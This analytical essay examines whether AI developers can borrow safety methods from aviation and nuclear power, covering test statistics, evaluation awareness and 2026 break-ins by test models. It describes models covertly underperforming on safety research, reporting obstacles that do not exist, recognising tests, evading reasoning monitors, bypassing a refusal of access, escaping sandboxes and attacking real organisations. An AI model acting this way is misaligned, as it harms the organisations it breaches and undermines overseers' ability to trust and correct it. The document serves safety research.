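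The case also supports aviation's methods. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet, investigators found the causes, and American airlines could not fly the aircraft again for twenty months. Commercial flying has remained extremely safe. Stricter methods can be imperfect and still be better than what AI developers do now.

But aviation could recover from its crashes because they left everyone else free to respond. Kroll and colleagues quote a saying among aviation safety people that "checklists are written in blood". Much of the strictness that AI reformers want to borrow came from a century of accidents that investigators could study, which makes aviation a major success of trial and error. The reformers hope that AI developers can use the lessons without having the accidents. Whether they can depends on how similar the technologies are.

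### Where AI differs from aircraft and reactors

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect than nuclear material, and is developing quickly in directions that experts can't predict. They add that people disagree far more about its risks than about those of a nuclear bomb. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and warnings and makes ambitious proposals seem less outlandish. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it is less help to an engineer who wants to reuse a method, since a method works only if its assumptions still hold.

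One such assumption is that there is a settled theory of how the machine works. AI developers lack one, as Yudkowsky complains. They can predict fairly well how a larger training run will affect a model's average accuracy at predicting text, but not which dangerous abilities or habits will come with it. OpenAI says safety cases for AI are so hard because each new level of capability brings behaviour that the previous level did not have.

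Attackers are a separate problem from accidents because they look for weak points. Most safety engineering is about accidents, and Feakins and colleagues observe that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields despite efforts to combine them. Nuclear regulators do plan for attackers. They usually specify the kind of attack a plant must be able to withstand, including the attackers' weapons and any help from inside, rather than treating an attack as a random failure with a known rate. The operator then has to show that its defences are good enough. AI developers could do the same for misuse, although a new jailbreak can spread to thousands of people in a day, which has no close equivalent in nuclear power.

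Frequent redesign makes these methods hard to apply to AI. Certifying a new airliner takes years, and the MCAS episode shows what can happen when a late change isn't properly analysed. AI developers alter their models far more often, and a small amount of extra training can change behaviour enough to invalidate earlier tests. Mylius offers a partial answer. Much of an STPA diagram describes the company, its monitors and its procedures, which change less than the model does, so analysts can reuse it and update the parts that a new model affects. Evidence about the model itself is much harder to reuse. A developer that required a new safety case for each important change would have to release models less often, which many advocates of stricter methods would consider a benefit.

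Aircraft and reactors don't try to defeat their own safety systems. An engineer can multiply the probability that a pump fails by the probability that its backup is out of service, because the pump is no more likely to fail when the backup is out. A model with aims of its own might wait until a safeguard is down before acting on them, like the thief in Yudkowsky's example who repays a small loan to get a large one.

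Clymer and colleagues' control argument avoids this problem by not using probabilities. The developer assumes that the model is trying to cause a catastrophe, has a team search for the model's best strategy, and tries to show that the safeguards would still stop it. Security engineers think this way, and it may be the most useful lesson for AI developers from the older industries' work on sabotage. But the argument depends on the team finding strategies about as good as the model's, and developers are trying to build models that find better strategies than any team of people could.

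## Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Developers decide whether to release a model largely based on tests, so it matters what passing those tests proves. Statisticians can answer this precisely for machines that fail at random. Their answer is discouraging even for those machines, and it rests on assumptions that are doubtful for AI.

### How many clean tests it takes

Call the chance that a model fails on any one task *p*. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident about the failure rate, a tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

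(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n × p ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes a thousand test tasks without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about three times in a thousand. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester needs three million tasks without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million tasks.

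If customers give the model 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million allows 100 failures a day. That would matter little if each failure were a badly formatted spreadsheet, but if it were an agent deleting a hospital's records, the developer would want to expect less than one failure a year, or less than one in 36.5 billion tasks. Under the rule, showing this would take about 110 billion tests without a failure, three times as many tasks as the model will do in that year.

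In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American road accidents killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

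Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, showed in 1993 that a clean record is only weak evidence that software will keep working. A tester who doesn't know how often a program fails might treat every failure rate as equally likely. If the program then runs for a time T without failing, the chance for this tester that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). So a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through the next year, and the tester would need 99 years without a failure to be 99% sure of another.

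Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, and a good reason to think it has no serious faults can justify much more confidence. That confidence comes mostly from the reason, though, and not from the test.

Gradual release limits how many people a self-driving car hurts before the company discovers a fault, which is a good reason to do it. But counting early use as testing doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to show that the car is safe. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to treating phased deployment as proof of safety. A small fleet can easily have a clean record just because it is small. A car that killed people ten times as often as human drivers do would still have about a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without a death. If the company put more cars on the road because of that record, it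 would expose more people to a danger it had not measured.

AI developers can run far more tests than car makers, so their larger problem is that the test tasks may not be representative of what the model will do later.

### Test tasks and real ones

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is a guide to designing tests that draws on the company's own mistakes. In it, Anthropic admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built, and that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

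Many safety tests give a model a single request and count how often it refuses. Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers both practices misleading. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and the user's intention becomes clear only over the whole conversation. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and respond to the first model's replies. If any of those replies is harmful, the whole conversation counts as a failure. By that standard, a model that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time would fail about 18% of twenty-reply conversations, even without persistent pressure from the user.

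Refusals are a poor measure of safety because a model that refused to discuss suicide at all would get a perfect score while failing people who needed help. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that scores can also depend on whether a question is multiple-choice and on the order of the answers.

Averages can also hide worse results on some subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, reports that in long conversations the model did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence campaigns.

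The rule of three also assumes that graders notice every failure. AI models now do much of the grading, and Anthropic says they may pass an answer that contains harmful information because it also includes a warning. If graders catch only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

### The version that testers see

The model that is tested may differ slightly from the one that is released. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, as Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Testing the stronger version is safer for judging ability, because if it can't do something dangerous, the weaker one probably can't either. It is less helpful for judging behaviour, because Anthropic's changes could have made the model's habits better or worse.

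Tests and deployment can also differ in their safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies to the finished product, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. The test is a good guide to what would happen if the safeguards failed, but it can't show how often they will fail.

Test results sometimes lead developers to change a model. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found Astra and its sister model Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which requests they refuse. Tests are meant to find such problems, but results from before the adjustment are only indirect evidence about the models OpenAI released.

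A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it, which determines what tools it has and how long it can work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company is still extending its tests to more of these set-ups and to longer tasks. The company also accepts that it can't put a model in every possible situation, so any set of tests is a proxy for how the model behaves in actual use.

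### What a model can do when it tries

A model may have a dangerous ability that a test doesn't reveal, because the testers may have given the model the wrong tools, asked in the wrong way or stopped too early.

Anthropic asked expert teams to complete difficult biology tasks in 16 hours with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken the teams 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to make new biological weapons. The teams also had considerable trouble with the software they used to access the model, which may explain some of the low scores. A determined attacker would have more than 16 hours to get that software working.

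A model might also perform worse than it can. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to some safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes how they then gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the work was presented as improving AI capabilities, but only about 10% when it was presented as safety research. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. In most of the original sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

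Marcus Williams, who commented on the results, said there was no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He thought it more likely that the model treated the tasks as suspicious and did them badly instead of openly refusing. That is less sinister, but it makes little difference to someone testing for dangerous abilities, because those tests are full of suspicious-looking tasks and a model that quietly does them badly will seem less capable than it is.

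Developers can reduce this problem by testing a version of the model that is more willing to help. To test whether Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, for example, Anthropic used a variant with less safety training. This probably deals with ordinary reluctance, but it would be less reliable against a model that deliberately underperformed so that its developers would underestimate it.

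### Models that notice the test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured evaluation awareness in a September 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During one experimental training run, the share of test cases in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers found that this awareness made models less likely to break rules covertly. A low rate of misbehaviour in the tests could therefore understate how often the models would misbehave elsewhere.

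Developers reported in 2026 that newer models showed more awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and OpenAI saw more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same Anthropic model with different safeguards, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

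A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always show in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports unspoken awareness in about 29% of transcripts. Investigators found awareness only in the model's internal activity in 6.5% of individual turns and only in its words in 0.8%, so counting only written remarks would have missed most of it.

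An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a definite choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures come from cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on LessWrong. cheema objects that Anthropic reported how common awareness was but said little about whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct for an error without knowing its direction.

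### What awareness changes

In an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers had suppressed the internal activity that represented being tested and run the audits again. The model became modestly more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, while other results barely changed. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made Opus 4.6 look slightly safer than it was. But Anthropic offers another possible explanation in a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, it would also do this with real requests, and suppressing the activity would remove a useful defence.

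*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a small experiment using a honeypot, a task that gives a model a tempting chance to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 had also cheated very little on most of peralice's other honeypots, and at first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. But the model did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed marking system, and it had misdescribed its work in some of the honeypots. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative, but they show how a model could learn to avoid obvious traps without becoming much more honest.

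OpenAI's evidence suggests the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across while working, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

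This seems to be because the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In the second case, they presumably mistook a genuine warning for a planted one and ignored it.

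Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right objective improved the results substantially and naming the wrong one made them worse. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line told Fable 5.2 that it was taking a benchmark and also something about what the benchmark measured.

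The real cases matched the test cases only roughly, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the study shows that awareness of being tested can make a model look more dangerous than it is, not just safer. The test was also useful for ranking the models, since those that did better in it tended to do better in real use, even though its estimates of their failure rates were badly wrong.

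A model can also mistake real life for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. After disclosing the first three cases, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A model that suspects every unusual situation is a test might likewise be careless in a real one.

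### How awareness shrinks the sample

Awareness weakens the statistical argument even if nobody knows which way it pushes behaviour. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 high-stakes test scenarios without doing anything harmful. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if it recognised some of the scenarios as tests, those show only how it behaves when it thinks somebody is watching. The effective sample is the number it didn't recognise:

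| Share of scenarios recognised | Scenarios left | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If Mythos 5.2's figure of 43% applied here, the damage would be modest, since a developer could run more tests. But a model is likely to recognise the most extreme scenarios most easily, because chances to steal its own weights or disable its monitors rarely turn up in ordinary work. If testers leave out the scenarios it recognises, the rest may be mostly mild and provide little evidence of how the model would behave when it could do the most harm. And if the model recognises a test without mentioning it, the testers may not know to leave that test out.

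A deceptive model would still have trouble if it sometimes failed to recognise tests. If it had a 90% chance of spotting each test and misbehaved whenever it missed one, it would get through 100 tests without misbehaving only about once in 38,000 attempts. To avoid being caught, it would have to behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, and so would pass up many real opportunities to do harm. This is a considerable benefit of testing, and it grows as developers make their tests more realistic. However, a model that waited would need only one opportunity to do harm that it was sure was real.

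### What tests do well

Testing works best for showing that a model lacks an ability. Someone who can't read Russian will fail a Russian exam whether or not they know it is an exam. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack even with good tools, patient prompting and a reward for success, evaluation awareness is not much of a concern. The remaining worry is that the model might be failing on purpose, and developers can look for that separately.

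Anthropic argued this way for Opus 5.5. It judged that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, because the model shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for helping with new ones. Specific weaknesses are better evidence than a low overall score because they show what the model can't do. But Anthropic had reached its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and Zvi asks what result would have changed the company's mind about later models. Unless a developer says beforehand what would count as failing, outsiders can't tell how hard the test was to pass.

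A score just below a threshold does little to rule out a true value above it. Anthropic concluded that its internal use of Mythos 5.2 was not doubling the speed of its AI research. Zvi objects that the best estimate of the speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. The top of that range is above two, so the estimate doesn't show that the speed-up was below two. Anthropic did soon treat the threshold as crossed, but said this was because of what it expected of future models.

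OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyber ability and High for AI self-improvement, so it can no longer argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

More realistic tests can narrow the gap between tests and real use. OpenAI has a new model continue anonymised conversations with customers, so the requests are ones that people really made. When the task involves tools, another AI model imitates the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files and a record of what happened the first time. But the imitated responses can be inconsistent, and better models are better at noticing this, so OpenAI expects to have to keep making its tests more realistic.

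It also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. The auditors can change a task, see how the model responds and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were in their way, trying to escape a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing records to replace missing ones. The auditors can't estimate a failure rate from a search like this, because they aren't sampling ordinary use, but they can find rare faults that a random sample of the same size would almost certainly miss.

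Tests can also track improvement. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of this drop could be because Mythos 5.2 is more suspicious that it is being tested, which is why Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, records of internal use, outside testers and interpretability.

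### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. OpenAI said in November that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

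This is a good example of testing before release working as intended. The company found a fault in a finished model's behaviour as well as its ability, and gave up a planned release because of it. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra detected that it was being tested, the tests still revealed the fault.

When tests catch a problem in one model, that shows they work to some extent, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that pass, because it doesn't show how many problems the tests miss. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi thinks similar scores from a more capable model mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone can't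 show whether he is right.

### How a faulty model would score

Passing a test supports only the claim that the tested version of a model, with the tools it was given and on similar tasks, misbehaves less often than a stated rate, as far as the graders could tell. To conclude that the model is safe, a developer also needs to know how a dangerous model would have done on the same test.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden fault, and that a sound model would always pass its tests. If a faulty model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to about 0.6%. If a faulty model could detect the tests and would pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to about 9%. The developer sees the same result in both cases and can't tell from it which figure applies. A failure would show that the model is faulty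 in either case, so tests are much better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one.

Developers can partly measure how well tests catch a faulty model by training one to misbehave in secret and seeing whether colleagues who don't know its secret can find it. But a fault put in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Outsiders can also check the tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a November 2026 arrangement under which staff from Transluce, an AI research organisation, will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

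In its August Risk Report, Anthropic considers severe and pervasive hidden misalignment in its models "somewhat unlikely", based on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. It concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely" only after also considering its experience with earlier models, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment tests.

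## Whether the danger begins before release

A test before release can only prevent harm that would happen after release. For most products, that is nearly all the harm. A car with bad brakes doesn't endanger the public while it is still in the factory, so its maker can finish it, test the brakes and fix them before selling it.

Korzekwa (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, called this approach the product safety model in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. He repeatedly found proposals for regulating AI in which a company builds and evaluates a system, then either releases it or goes back to work on it. One diagram from the US Department of Defense places formal evaluation after the department has finished developing or acquiring a system. Korzekwa thought the model was a reasonable place to start, because regulators already understand such rules, but that it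 could not be enough for advanced AI.

Regulators restrict how some products are tested before they go on sale, because the tests themselves could hurt people. An American drug company, for example, has to apply to the government before it gives a new drug to its first volunteer. AI developers generally need no such permission to test a model.

### Harm from a model nobody has released

Korzekwa's first objection is that examining a finished AI system doesn't reliably show how it will behave later. In one of his examples, which involves no intelligence, a researcher simulating the evolution of digital organisms wanted to stop them from reproducing faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured it in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster. The organisms passed the test by evolving to recognise that environment and stop reproducing there.

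Korzekwa's second objection is that AI can do serious harm during development. The product safety model protects people by giving influence only to systems that have passed their tests, but this doesn't work if a system can gain influence that nobody gave it. He argued that escaping a data centre might not take much ability. In 1988 the Morris worm, a simple program that copied itself from machine to machine, reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within a day.

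The worm was tiny, however, and a frontier model is so large that few computers could run a copy. That makes it harder for a model to spread as the worm did, but a model can do damage without copying itself, by attacking other computers from the ones its developer already runs it on.

Two years later, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued more broadly that a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders as soon as a company has it. It contrasted such models with cars and toys, for which crash tests and choking tests are suitable because these products mainly endanger their users.

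Once a model's weights exist, someone could steal them, even if the company never runs the model again. Taking the model off the market or forbidding staff to use it ends only the risk from that use. Employees could misuse a model in secret, with nobody outside the company aware that it exists. METR also feared that an AI agent with unintended aims might act on them while the company was training it or using it internally. The agent might sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade people to help it.

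A test run after months of internal use cannot prevent anything that happened in those months. METR goes further, saying that pre-deployment testing "does nothing" to catch misbehaviour in training or internal use. That is slightly too strong, because a test can reveal a tendency that staff then know to look for.

METR tests models itself, and it does not want developers to stop. It accepts that tests before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for cyberattacks, and calls them probably necessary. It wants developers to add other measures:

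- They should forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and not build one that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous abilities before staff start using a model widely.
- They should secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones, and monitor how people and agents use models inside the company.
- They should publish how they decide whether to develop a more powerful model, disclose dangerous abilities even in models they haven't released, and protect employees who report problems.

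OpenAI's 2025 framework went some way towards this by requiring safeguards during development, but only for models at its upper threshold, Critical.

### Break-ins during testing

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems while the companies were testing the models. Much of the evidence comes from reports by the companies responsible, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives one victim's account. The Australian government described a third case, a break-in at a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

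| | Three organisations | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Date in 2026 | From April | 18 June | 11 to 13 July |
| Stage | Cybersecurity tests before release | Internal test of ability | Internal cybersecurity test, after related behaviour in training |
| Kind of failure | Test machines had internet access by mistake | An agent got round a refusal of access | Agents got out through unknown software flaws |
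| What the models reached | A company's database, a security firm's systems and another company's application | Public and non-public files | 41 production servers and four private code repositories |
| Known harm | Access to several hundred rows of data; malicious code ran on 15 systems | Access to aggregate statistics and internal file names; no sign of access to patient records | Theft of credentials and some internal data; no sign of tampering with public models |
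| Who discovered it | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | OpenAI, in a review of old activity | Hugging Face, which didn't know the source |
| Who reported it | Anthropic, on 30 July | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, and the prime minister told the public two weeks later | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in began two months earlier, during training, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried and failed to attack the internal service that supplied agents with software. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had used the service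 to reach the internet.

One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the service as a message board during an evaluation called ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, and staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the flaws it knew about and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by the next day.

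In ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and the agents rarely gave up.

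On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI system, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, while investigating an alert about their activity on its network. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

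Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

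OpenAI found that some agents read the message board, concluded that the activity was wrong and left. A few tried to stop other agents from transferring private data.

OpenAI chose the period that the outside reviewers could examine, which excluded the events in May. It could also redact non-public information, although the reviewers say they disclosed any omission that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The evidence that the behaviour started in training therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The finding embarrasses the company, which makes it easier to believe. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into questions including whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

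After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that Claude had broken into a real organisation in six of the 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic contacted had noticed anything. Irregular, an outside firm that builds and runs cybersecurity tests, had set up the environment, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left it connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also places these incidents before deployment.

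The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that publishing its malicious code would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broken into one.

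In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when the portal blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the block. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August but took another 30 days to tell the government, which it did by emailing a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The portal's owners had not noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

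### Bad settings or dangerous tests

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been carrying out their assigned tasks and mistook everything they could reach for part of the exercise. The company lists ordinary precautions that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests and telling the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

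OpenAI also had ordinary opportunities to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but didn't run it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

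Some safeguards were off for a good reason. A company can't find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack if a filter blocks every attempt. But a test becomes more dangerous as it draws out a dangerous ability more successfully, and the need to remove filters doesn't justify turning off every safeguard. A secure boundary around the test needn't affect the model's score, and monitoring needn't either, unless the model detects it.

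It is harder to blame bad settings for what happened between 5 and 8 July. OpenAI took many of the usual steps after an intrusion. It shut down the compromised service, removed the access that agents had abused, blocked the known flaws and told the software's maker. Agents then got out through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. Security teams expect human attackers to do this too, but they don't usually give those attackers access to internal computers and ask them to keep trying. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

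The Medicare breach doesn't fit the explanation well either. The agent was doing research online, so its internet access was apparently intentional, and a better-sealed test environment would not have addressed the problem. Neither this agent nor the one with the spreadsheet in May was taking a hacking test, so a company that took special care only with cybersecurity tests would have missed both incidents.

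Anthropic's case best supports blaming the settings, since its models used basic methods and an open connection. But the consequences depended on what was using that connection. The mistake would probably have done no harm if an ordinary program had been running on the same machines. Claude used the connection to break into companies that nobody at Anthropic had associated with the test.

The two explanations are compatible. If a chemist breathes poisonous fumes because someone switched off the extractor fan, the accident has two causes, the missing ventilation and the poisonous fumes. Better practice could probably have prevented most of the harm in 2026, but it is needed because a capable agent with tools is hazardous while its developer is training and testing it.

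A company that runs tests on a large scale also can't dismiss a failure just because it is rare. Anthropic's six harmful runs amount to about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that did a million similar runs a year would expect about 43 break-ins. The true rate depends on how often the test machines are wrongly connected, and it should fall if Anthropic checks them better.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic, partly because only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, though it warns that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI, by contrast, found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind its main model, because some succeeded and earned a reward.

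Korzekwa and METR see the incidents as confirmation that harm can begin before release. The main model in the Hugging Face case is an especially clear example, because OpenAI never intended to release it, so a rule that applied only at release would never have covered it.

The incidents are less useful for judging how bad such harm could become, because nobody was hurt and the victims could repair their systems. The incidents also provide little evidence about misuse by employees, which played no part in them. They provide indirect evidence about theft, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a computer cluster in its research network on 19 July, and a human intruder with similar tools might have done the same.

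These break-ins also complicate METR's advice to test earlier. They happened during tests and training, so more tests earlier could have created more opportunities for them. A developer needs secure test environments and working monitors before it starts testing, so METR's advice on monitoring and security is more urgent than its advice to test earlier. OpenAI followed roughly that order when it paused and made repairs after the Hugging Face break-in.

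### How pathogen laboratories do it

METR points out that governments require strong security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone has a product to sell. Those rules address much the same dangers that METR lists. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, though he died before any trial.

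Laboratories choose one of four biosafety levels before they start work, depending on the organism and what they plan to do with it. At the highest level, used for viruses such as Ebola, staff work in sealed rooms, often in suits with their own air supply. American law also requires a laboratory to register before possessing certain pathogens and toxins, and the government checks the background of everyone who will have access. A laboratory that loses one of them, or lets it escape, has to tell the government immediately, whereas OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it.

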